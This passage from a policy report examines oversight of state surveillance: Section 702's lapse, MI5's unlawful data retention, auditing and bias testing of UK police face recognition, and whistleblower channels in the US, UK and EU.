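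The dispute has affected the law itself. Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it to 30 April after longer renewals failed (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026), then for another 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). Democrats opposed a further extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*), and the law lapsed in mid-June.

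The court orders that allow collection to continue expire on 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In November, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Wyden and others want a warrant requirement first. A warrant would require a judge's approval before an agent could search the data, but it would not help with a tool whose use nobody treats as a search.

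### How MI5 kept data unlawfully for years

Under British law, MI5, the domestic security service, must limit who can see and copy the messages it intercepts, and destroy them when the reason for keeping them ends. The minister and the Judicial Commissioner may approve an interception warrant only if they are satisfied that MI5 has arrangements to carry out these duties.

For years MI5 could not be sure that it carried them out in one of its main "technology environments", the computer systems where staff stored and analysed this material. In 2016 an internal team reported that data might be in "ungoverned spaces", contrary to policy. MI5 did not tell IPCO until February 2019. Inspectors spent a week there in March, and on 5 April Adrian Fulford, then the Commissioner, described MI5's handling of the data as "undoubtedly unlawful". The Home Secretary made a short statement to parliament in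 May. The details became public in June, when the government had to disclose documents in Liberty's legal challenge to the Investigatory Powers Act.

Liberty and Privacy International then took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. On 30 January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held material unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019, and it criticised MI5's senior management. By the tribunal's account, MI5 did not tell the Commissioner or his predecessors about the problem for more than four years. The tribunal also found that successive Home Secretaries had approved warrants unlawfully from late 2016, because the Home Office had received warnings by then and had not made adequate enquiries. It let the warrants stand and did not order MI5 to destroy the data.

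MI5 seems to have treated the matter as a technical risk that it could manage while it looked for a solution, rather than as a breach of the law that it had to report. It continued to describe the safeguards as adequate in its warrant applications. Fulford wrote that he could not reconcile the briefings the Commissioners had received with what MI5 had known for a long time. Ministers had received hints in general terms, but nobody in the Home Office pressed for an explanation.

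Inspectors missed the problem mainly because they looked at the beginning of the process. They read applications, warrants and analysts' reasons, which were generally in good order. For storage and deletion, they relied largely on MI5's written arrangements, which appeared adequate. To find the fault, an inspector would have had to take an intercepted message that MI5 should have deleted and search every part of the system for surviving copies. That requires access to the system and knowledge of where copies accumulate. The error reports did not reveal the problem because MI5 had not classed it as an error.

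IPCO afterwards began to examine how agencies store and delete data, and from 2020 it extended these checks to the police and other authorities. In 2019 the Commissioners could also have stopped approving MI5's warrants, and MI5 knew this. They went on approving them after MI5 had introduced extra controls. Fulford wrote that MI5's use of the system was in effect in "special measures", the British term for close supervision of a failing school.

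### What made the audits effective

Log reviews worked well for the FBI's ordinary searches because each search left an entry that auditors could trace to a user. They could find the batch of donors' names and ask who had run it and why. The reviews could not find copies left in MI5's system or searches through the FBI's filter, because neither produced an entry. The software's designers decide what goes into a log and may unintentionally leave something out. An auditor therefore also needs to use the system directly, with the help of an engineer who can ask what else it does. The Justice Department's lawyers discovered the truth about the NSA's alert list in a similar way, at a briefing on how it worked.

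Written reasons made the entries useful. The inspector general thinks they also prevented some bad searches, because staff had to consider the legal test before searching. One mid-sized FBI office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search since June 2023, including searches for foreigners. Its lawyers reported no unreasonable burden, and its agents liked having a record to rely on if anyone questioned them later.

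It is harder to tell how much the audits contributed to the fall in improper searches, because the FBI made many changes within a few years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to separate the effects of these changes, but it considers the change of default, which removed most accidental searches, a major cause. Audit reports had shown how many searches were accidental, though auditors did not design the change.

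Penalties probably helped too, although the FBI rarely imposed them. Between June 2023 and November 2024 it decided more than 800 cases of improper searches and found negligence in six. Those six employees lost access to the data until they had retrained, and none has been found negligent again. Some employees had waited months for a decision. Typing errors now go through a quicker procedure, which should reduce the fear of being punished for them.

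Pressure on the agencies mattered more than penalties for individuals. The FBI began requiring written reasons after the court rejected its rules in 2018, and improved them after the court criticised the menu in 2021. In the Netherlands, ministers ignored a recommendation to destroy data, but the services had to obey an order to destroy it. An auditor that cannot issue orders needs a court or an approving body that will act on its reports.

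The inspector general had only one year of data under the new act and would not conclude that the FBI's problems were over. The FBI's own audit office, which supplies the Justice Department's lawyers with much of their information, has had more than a dozen vacancies throughout its existence. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would lose its separate status and become part of the FBI's Inspection Division.

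## Auditing police face recognition: logs, samples and accuracy tests

An outside auditor of police face recognition needs a log entry naming the user for each search, as the FBI's auditors had. The system has to create the entry at the time of the search, because officers cannot be expected to remember months later which threshold applied or which faces the search returned.

### What each search should leave behind

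Software can fill in most of the log entry for a retrospective search, but the officer has to write the reason and, later, the decision and the outcome.

| Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| User, date and time | Whether this person had the training and authority to search |
| Reason and case number | Whether the case exists and the offence is serious enough |
| Submitted image and its source | Whether the police obtained it lawfully, and whether it was clear enough to use |
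| Database or watchlist, with its version | Whether it held faces that the police should have deleted |
| Software version and match threshold | Whether anyone changed the settings |
| Candidates returned, with scores | How many wrong faces officers saw, and from which groups |
| Decisions by the operator and the investigator | How often a person rejected the software's suggestion |
| Outcome | Whether the match was right, and what happened to the person if it was wrong |

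The outcome is the hardest information to collect, because it may be recorded weeks later in a different computer system. Without it, nobody can work out how often the police act on a wrong match.

From December 2027 the AI Act will require remote biometric identification systems to log at least the time of each use, the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These minimum logs need not include the reason for the search, the match threshold or the outcome. They also need not include images that produced no match, so if an officer searched for a neighbour's photograph and found nothing, an auditor relying on them could not see whose photograph it was.

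The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement in British data protection law for police systems to log a justification whenever someone consulted a record. The government argued that an officer with a bad motive would be unlikely to record it. That is true, but an auditor can still test a false reason. If the officer cites a burglary, the auditor can open the burglary file and see whether the picture came from it.

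The police should not be able to change the log afterwards. A common method uses a hash, a short code that is computed from a record and changes if anyone alters the record. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and every night the system sends the latest hash to the auditor. If somebody later edits or deletes an entry, the recalculated hashes will no longer match the one the auditor holds. This method detects later changes, but not false information that an officer entered originally.

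### How many searches to check

Suppose a share p of the 25,000 monthly searches of the Police National Database is improper, and an auditor samples n of them at random. Each sampled search is proper with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one improper search is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Improper searches among 25,000 | Chance that 300 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
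|---|---|---|
| 250 (1%) | 95% | about 300 |
| 50 (0.2%) | 45% | about 1,450 |
| 10 (0.04%) | 11% | about 6,500 |

The formula gives about 7,500 draws for the last row because it allows for the same search being drawn twice. An auditor who removes each search from the pool once it is drawn needs about 6,500. At 15 minutes each, 300 checks take 75 hours, while 6,500 checks every month would require about 13 full-time auditors.

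These figures assume that the auditor recognises every improper search in the sample. If half of the improper searches look legitimate in the records, the 95% in the first row falls to 78%. An auditor who checks 300 searches and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of searches are improper, but 1% would still be 250 searches a month.

The sample size an auditor needs depends mostly on how rare the problem is and very little on how many searches there are. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* includes Home Office figures for 2023–24, when the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the national database and South Wales Police ran 1,727. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a problem that affects 1% of a year's searches, an auditor would need to check about 300 searches from the Met and 280 from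 South Wales. Checking all 43 forces in England and Wales this way would take at most 12,900 checks a year, or about two auditors, so cost is a poor reason not to do it.

To find rare abuse, auditors can use a computer to flag searches with no valid case number, repeated searches for one face, searches outside the user's shift, or a user who searches far more than colleagues in the same job. Suppose that ten searches in a month are improper, and that the flags pick out eight of them along with 1% of the proper ones. The auditor would find those eight by reading about 260 entries, while a random sample of that size would probably contain none. However, flags catch only the patterns that somebody anticipated, and officers can learn to avoid them, so auditors still need the random sample.

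### The fault in the national database

Auditors also have to know how often the software is wrong. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports this for the German company Cognitec's software, which the Police National Database uses. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It mixed their pictures with about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

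It then ran two kinds of search. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's picture was in the database, and with no threshold the software ranked the right face first in all but three. In the other 3,914 the picture was not in the database, so any face above the threshold was a mistake. The table gives the share of the second kind that returned at least one wrong face and the share of the first kind that found the right person.

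| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong face, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80 the rate was 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men, so neither sex nor ethnicity alone explains the figure for Black women. People over 41 were also much less likely than younger people to produce a wrong match.

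Wrong matches harm people whose photographs are in the database. The wrong faces usually belong to the same group as the face in the submitted image, so a search for an unknown Black woman tends to bring up other Black women. The laboratory also estimated who would be the wrong top match at a threshold of 0.70 if the submitted images followed the pattern of arrests. White men make up 69% of arrests among the three groups but would be 29% of the wrong top matches. For Asian men, the figures are 7% and 27%.

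The pattern in these results is more reliable than the exact rates, which do not carry over directly to real searches. The real database holds about 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the test, so more wrong faces should pass any given threshold. Its photographs are also not evenly divided between groups. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, unlike many CCTV stills.

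### Who knew, and when

Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men. The department received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Ministers learned of them in October 2024, and the final report arrived in April 2025 and was published on 4 December 2025.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found from internal documents that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

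The police had a reasonable argument for a lower threshold. Someone investigating a rape would rather look through ten wrong faces than miss the right one, and an officer is supposed to check each face before anyone acts on it. The software's results also differ by race at a higher threshold. At 0.90, it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

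However, the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many good leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches. The loss would be larger for blurred images, but some of the missing results must have been wrong faces. If forces had recorded outcomes, the council could have taken a few hundred of the searches that no longer returned anyone and counted how many had originally led to the right person. That count would have been a much better basis for its decision than complaints from forces.

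The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that level, which suggests that the police use one of them. The differences between groups are plain at those thresholds. The department described the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances", which seems too mild if the circumstances include the setting in daily use.

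A regulator should be told directly when tests find bias in face recognition. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, shows that the ICO learned of the bias only in the week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The ICO had published its first audit of police face recognition in August 2025, four months after the Home Office received the final report. With a deadline for reporting test results, like the ten working days that British intelligence agencies have to report an error, the ICO would have learned of the bias in the spring of 2024.

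### Officers as the safeguard

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and then an investigator check every possible match. The laboratory did not test these checks, which were outside the scope of its study.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined it after the government asked whether the bias had affected anyone. Its November 2026 report counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. If this percentage measures the same thing as the 56% recorded before the brief change, a larger share of searches now returns possible matches.

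Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the *Guardian*'s account of the inspection, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Kathryn Stone, the inspector responsible, called for clearer law and stronger national standards. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why.

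Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from national database searches by November 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but the record depends on forces noticing and reporting their own mistakes, and it leaves out people whom officers questioned but did not arrest.

An auditor could measure operators' review of matches directly by adding test images to their ordinary workload. If the person in the image is not in the database, every candidate match is wrong and the operator should reject them all. A few hundred of these tests would show how often operators accept a wrong face, and whether they do so more often for some groups. Police would have to agree to spend time on fake cases, and the system would have to withdraw each one before officers acted on it.

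The Home Office has bought replacement software from the French company Idemia. In the laboratory's tests, it found every person who was in the database and returned no wrong faces at a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This is a large improvement, but the tests used good photographs. A finding of "no significant variation" can mean that the test was too small to detect any. At a threshold of 0.85, the older software returned about eight wrong matches in 3,914 searches. None of them involved a white volunteer, but there were too few for the laboratory to call the difference between groups significant. Recording the outcomes of real searches would soon provide much larger samples.

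### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO began with the South Wales and Gwent forces because they were early users of the technology, as it announced in August (ICO, 2025). It agreed the audit's scope with both forces, which is a sensible way to get cooperation but also lets a force steer an auditor away from its worst records. According to Computer Weekly, the published summary gave the priority of each recommendation but few specifics.

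The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes the next audits, which covered Essex and Leicestershire. Essex had paused its live system over risks of inaccuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that one audited force had used face recognition for more than ten years, but the ICO had to tell it to include its searches of the national database in its policy.

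In August 2026 the ICO combined the results from five forces. It had made 107 recommendations, about 21 for each force, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Forces needed clearer records of what personal data they used, where it came from and who they shared it with. They also had to make sure that they took images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources and didn't keep them too long.

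Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that forces complied better in live use than in retrospective searches. The gap isn't surprising, since live deployments attract journalists and campaigners and desk searches don't. It suggests that auditors should spend more of their time on retrospective searches, which the public cannot see.

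Findings of this kind show how well a force is managed, but not how many searches were improper. Estimating that would require a random sample of the log, which a force with poor records cannot supply. The ICO can fine a force or order it to change its practice, so it can insist on better logs. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, the ICO asked for rules on how new technology should be independently tested and suggested that the planned oversight body could set the technical standards. It also warned that two regulators might reach contradictory decisions about the same force.

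### Checking the figures from live cameras

An auditor could check the Met's count of ten false alerts in a year by attending some deployments without notice and counting the false alerts. Volunteers added to the watchlist could walk past the cameras at the same time to show how often the system misses people on the list. Police logs can't record these misses because officers don't know about them.

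The police delete biometric data from live deployments within a day, which protects passers-by but makes later checks harder by removing the evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the two pictures matched in each alert, sealed for the auditor, and delete everyone else's data.

Auditors should also ask which numbers a police force used to calculate its error rate. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. A civil liberties group disputes how police calculated the error rate. Nine errors amount to one in about 153,000 faces scanned, or one for roughly every 14 arrests. The rate per face scanned matters to someone deciding whether to walk down the street. The number of errors per arrest is closer to what an officer needs to know when an alert arrives, though the best figure would be the share of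 all alerts that were wrong.

Logs can reveal bias in whom officers choose to check, which accuracy tests miss. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities were 24% of those South Wales Police selected for face checks on officers' phones, against about 7% of the area's population. The comparison is rough, because officers work mostly in places that may be more diverse than the area as a whole. The laboratory noted that in retrospective searches too, the choice of images to submit can affect the balance of the results more than the software does.

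### Searches that leave no entry

A log records only the searches made through the system that keeps it. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of face pictures from the internet and let police officers search them through an app. It often gave them free trial accounts, so an auditor might find no contract or invoice.

In February 2020 *BuzzFeed News* obtained Clearview AI's client list, which covered more than 2,200 police forces, companies and other organisations in 27 countries, including Sweden and Belgium. Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor in February 2021 because employees had used the app without authorisation. Belgium's interior minister confirmed in October 2021 that the federal police had tried it. Even a perfect audit of either country's official face recognition system would have missed these searches, because they ran on the company's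 computers.

Auditors have some ways to find face searches that are missing from the log. A force's internet records can show visits to face search sites, which is how Liberty's journalists learned about visits to PimEyes at the Met. The law could also require companies that sell face searches to give regulators a list of accounts registered to police email addresses. Neither method would detect searches an officer makes on a private phone with a private email address.

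A third method is for the auditor to sample cases in which police identified an unknown person and check how they did it. If police cite a tip in the file, there should be a record of who gave it. If they cite a face search, it should appear in the search log. This method is slow and misses searches made without a case file. If an officer looks up a stranger's face out of curiosity, for example, the only other person likely to know is a colleague.

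## Whistleblower channels for secret or sensitive uses

A police employee who sees a colleague look up a stranger's face can usually tell a supervisor. If the supervisor already knows, or the force ordered the practice, the employee needs someone outside the force to report to. Some of the information may be secret, so giving it to a journalist could be a crime. The usual solution is a protected disclosure, in which the law names people who may receive the report and forbids the employer to punish the person who makes it. The United States has the longest record of channels for reporting on secret work, and these have often failed the people who used them.

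### The American route to Congress

US intelligence staff fall outside the general whistleblower law of 1989. Congress gave them a separate procedure in 1998 because it believed fear of reprisal was keeping information from its intelligence committees. The procedure covers an "urgent concern", which means a serious abuse or breach of the law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for reporting such a concern. It does not cover differences of opinion about policy.

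DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history by Congress's research service, sets out the steps:

1. An employee or contractor reports the concern to an inspector general, the internal watchdog of an agency or of the intelligence agencies as a whole.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible, and sends a credible one to the head of the agency or, for the watchdog of all the agencies, to the Director of National Intelligence.
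3. That official has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the report credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first give notice and then follow the official's instructions on protecting secrets.

A credible report should reach Congress within 21 days. An agency head with a conflict of interest must return the report, which then goes through the Director or, for the military agencies, the Secretary of Defense. Courts cannot review any of these decisions.

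### Protection against reprisal

The 1998 Act did not forbid agencies from punishing people who used the route. An agency can dismiss people or withdraw their security clearances, without which they cannot do intelligence work anywhere. In October 2012, President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 prohibited both kinds of reprisal but did not mention contractors. Congress put the protections into law in 2014, again without covering contractors, and extended them to contractors in January 2018.

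Enforcement is still weak. An inspector general who finds a reprisal can only recommend a remedy, which the agency head must "carefully consider" but may refuse. The employee can then ask for a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies, but has no right to one, according to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* If a panel meets, it has 270 days to decide, and its recommendation does not bind the agency either.

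The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) says the office closed three requests for a panel in the six months to March 2026 and had 28 under evaluation. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than four years, even with no new requests. The office moved the work to its lawyers in February to speed it up. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from the campaign group POGO, calls the protections "toothless" without an independent enforcer.

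Anonymity is also limited. The inspector general may not reveal an employee's identity without consent unless an investigation makes it unavoidable, but this rule does not bind a politician or journalist who learns the name. Some staff may not know their rights. In August 2026 a watchdog found that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements did not comply with whistleblower law (Wagner 2026, *Watchdog*).

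### Drake and Snowden

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, believed that the agency was spying on Americans without warrants and wasting money on a failing data-analysis system called Trailblazer. From 2001 he raised these concerns with his superiors, the agency's inspector general and congressional staff. He also gave evidence to the Defense Department's inspector general, who was examining a complaint about Trailblazer. Little changed, and he later began talking to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*.

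FBI agents searched Drake's house in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. The case collapsed in June 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. He received probation and community service.

Prosecutors did not charge Drake for using the official channels, and defenders of those channels can fairly point out that the investigation followed leaks to the press. But Drake maintained that he gave the reporter nothing classified, and that some of the papers in his house were copies he had kept for the Defense Department's inspector general. John Crane, a former senior official in that inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had passed whistleblowers' names to criminal investigators, which, if true, means the official channel put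 Drake at risk.

Edward Snowden worked at the NSA for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. Officials argued that he could have gone to an inspector general or to Congress, since the 1998 procedure covered contractors. The NSA found no complaint from him and one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute. Snowden says he raised his concerns with more than ten people. He also took many documents about spying on foreign governments, which were hard to present as evidence of illegal conduct.

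In Snowden's defence, he would have had little protection if he had reported internally, because the 2012 directive did not mention contractors. An inspector general would probably have told him that the bulk collection of telephone records was lawful, since the surveillance court had approved it and the intelligence committees knew about it. George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general at the time, said in 2014 that his office could have explained to Snowden what he had misunderstood. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme.

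The official channel would probably have received Snowden's complaint about the telephone records and changed nothing. It works much better for employees who report that colleagues are breaking the rules than for those who think the overseers have approved something illegal.

### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence employee reported that President Trump had used a telephone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found within 14 days that the complaint was credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on 26 August.

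Maguire did not forward the complaint within seven days. White House lawyers told him that executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential, covered much of it. The Justice Department then advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community and the call was not an intelligence activity. Atkinson could not send the complaint himself, but he could tell the committees that it existed, and did so in early September. Maguire handed it over on 25 September, about three weeks late. The House impeached Trump in December.

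Congress later gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what is urgent, and dropped the requirement that the matter fall within the Director's responsibilities. These changes weakened the Justice Department's argument, but they also let an inspector general who interprets "urgent" narrowly end the process alone. In 2019 Atkinson wrote that previous Directors had sent complaints to Congress even when they were not urgent. A flowchart in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's 2026 report shows the process ending once the office finds a complaint not urgent. DeVine reads the law as still letting the employee inform the committees.

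The office received seven such complaints in the six months to March 2026, and none reached Congress. It judged three complaints not urgent and two complainants ineligible. One person withdrew, and one case was still open. Some of these decisions look right; for example, one complaint concerned an individual's employment dispute. In another case, the office received more evidence only after the 14 days had run out.

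The inspector general's job is not secure either. Trump dismissed Atkinson in 2020, and *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) counts nearly 20 inspectors general he has fired.

The Ukraine complaint is still disputed. ODNI (2026) released newly declassified documents and accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand information and two biased witnesses. The complainant had not heard the call, but the White House's record of it confirmed the complaint's main claim. The law also required Atkinson to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible.

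### Eight months without instructions

In the spring of 2025, another intelligence employee made a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, and her general counsel's office. The employee alleged that distribution of a highly classified report had been restricted for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed, also for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*).

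Whistleblower Aid (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers, gives the fullest chronology. On 4 June 2025 Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. On 6 June the employee asked for instructions on contacting the committees securely. Three days later Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second, but nobody told the employee. Johnson's office asked Gabbard's lawyers for the instructions at least once a month, without success.

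The inspector general's office finally showed the complaint to eight congressional leaders on 2 February 2026, but they had to return their copies and could not take notes. Three weeks later, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees complained in a letter (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) that the employee still had no instructions. They also wrote that the text they saw was heavily redacted and that the government had refused to give them the underlying report, citing executive privilege.

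According to Newsday, Gabbard said she thought the matter had ended in June, learned in December that she had to act, and did so at once. Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October 2025, blamed the delay partly on the complexity of the material, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. Fox would not have called the complaint urgent. The Republican chairs of both committees rejected it as politically motivated.

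Senator Mark Warner argued that the law required delivery within 21 days. That seems doubtful, because those deadlines apply to reports that an inspector general finds credible, and Johnson had not found this one credible. The employee had to use the direct route instead, and Gabbard's lawyer was right that the law sets no deadline for the Director's instructions. So the official accused in a complaint can block it by doing nothing. Even if Gabbard's account is accurate, her lawyers' failure to pass on a request was enough to hold up the complaint for months. The rule that refers an agency head's conflict of interest to the Director does not help when the complaint is about the Director.

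One of Gabbard's advisers had also moved into the inspector general's office in May 2025 while still reporting to her. Lynch (2025), a Democratic congressman, asked the office for assurances that Gabbard's attacks on its independence had not compromised its work. Gabbard's spokeswoman replied that the adviser was part of the transition team and had found politicisation in the office.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a remedy in section 306 of the bill, which would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers the security instructions within seven days. This would set a deadline and take the task away from the Director. Tom Cotton, who had dismissed the complaint against Gabbard, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) for the committee in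 May, so the change seems to have support in both parties.

### Britain's narrower channel

Britain's main whistleblowing law, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, has covered police officers since 2004. An officer who reports unlawful face searches to the Information Commissioner can claim compensation if the force retaliates. The law excludes staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and it does not protect anyone who commits an offence by making the disclosure. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, intelligence staff commit an offence if they disclose information about their work without authority, even after they leave. They cannot argue in court that the disclosure was in the public interest.

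The intelligence agencies have internal advisers and an outside staff counsellor. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also lets staff give information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner without breaching their duty of confidence, if it concerns the Commissioner's work. If someone at MI5 had done so, its unlawful storage of data might have come to light before 2019. But this provision gives staff no remedy if their employer punishes them. It would also probably not help with police platforms that use only ordinary crime records, because of the limits on the Commissioner's remit.

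In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a public-interest defence and a statutory commissioner to receive and investigate reports of wrongdoing that it would otherwise be an offence to disclose. The National Security Act 2023 replaced older spying laws but left the Official Secrets Act 1989 in place and did not create the commissioner.

### The EU's AI Act and its whistleblowers

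Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including police officers, civilian staff, trainees, former employees and people working for suppliers or subcontractors. They can report inside the organisation or go straight to a regulator, which has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove it had another reason.

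To be protected, people must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it. An officer who makes an honest mistake about the AI Act's complicated scope can therefore keep this protection.

| What someone in or near a police force reports | Does the EU protection apply? |
|---|---|
| A live face search without the required approval | Yes |
| A supplier's secret scraping of faces from the internet to build a database | Yes, for the supplier's staff too |
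| A search of recorded images without the approval that Article 26(10) requires | Only once that duty applies, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| A face search exclusively for national security | Probably not, because the AI Act does not cover the use |
| Any breach, if the report contains classified information | National secrecy law still applies and may forbid the report |

The exclusions in the last two rows cover many of the uses that outsiders are least likely to discover. The directive leaves national security to the member states and does not affect their laws on classified information. A government could therefore limit whistleblower protection by classifying watchlists or the technical details of a system. Member states may give more protection than the directive requires, so a country could create a channel with security-cleared staff for such reports.

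Until December 2027, an employee who reports improper searches of recorded images may have to rely on national law for protection. The EU Whistleblower Directive's list of EU laws includes the General Data Protection Regulation but not the separate data protection directive for the police.

The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, opened a reporting tool in late November 2025 (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says people can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer questions through a secure inbox. The tool is for people with a professional connection to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, or AI systems that the office supervises. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* says it also covers organisations that use the systems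 under the office's direct supervision.

National regulators oversee most police face recognition, so an officer would normally report to one of them. An engineer at a company whose language model analyses seized phones might be able to use the whistleblower tool. Members of the public without such a connection cannot use it. The European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a name and contact details.

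For its first eight months, the reporting tool offered anonymity but no legal protection. The Commission warned users that the directive would not protect them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act until 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

### When the channel does not work

Constantin Bucur worked in the telephone-tapping department of the Romanian Intelligence Service. In 1996 he noticed that the records of the taps were incomplete and that many targets were journalists, politicians and business people. He told his superiors, who reprimanded him. A member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service then advised him to go public. He held a press conference and played recordings of tapped calls, and a military court gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

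In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that Bucur's conviction for disclosing telephone surveillance by the Romanian Intelligence Service violated his freedom of expression. The court found that he had no effective official channel, because the irregularities concerned his own superiors and formally approaching the parliamentary committee would probably have achieved nothing. It held that the public interest in learning of illegal surveillance outweighed the damage to the service. It also found his trial unfair, partly because the Romanian courts had refused to examine whether the material deserved its top-secret classification.

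The judgment does not give intelligence staff a general right to go to the press. The court considers, among other things, whether the person had a workable alternative, whether the information was genuine and how much harm its release caused. A state with an effective official channel therefore has a much stronger case against someone who leaks, which gives police and security services their own reason to want one.

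### A channel for police AI

A police employee should be able to report to someone outside the force and the interior ministry who has the security clearance to see everything. This could be a commissioner with a few investigators and an engineer. Clearance is not enough without technical access to the records. The Intelligence Community Inspector General, for example, has a legal right of direct access to information but lacks technical access to most records outside the Director's office. It often has to request them from units led by, or closely tied to, the people under investigation.

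Whistleblower reports about police face recognition need a fast response, because forces quickly delete much of the evidence from live deployments. The recipient should therefore be able to order a force to preserve records on the day a report arrives.

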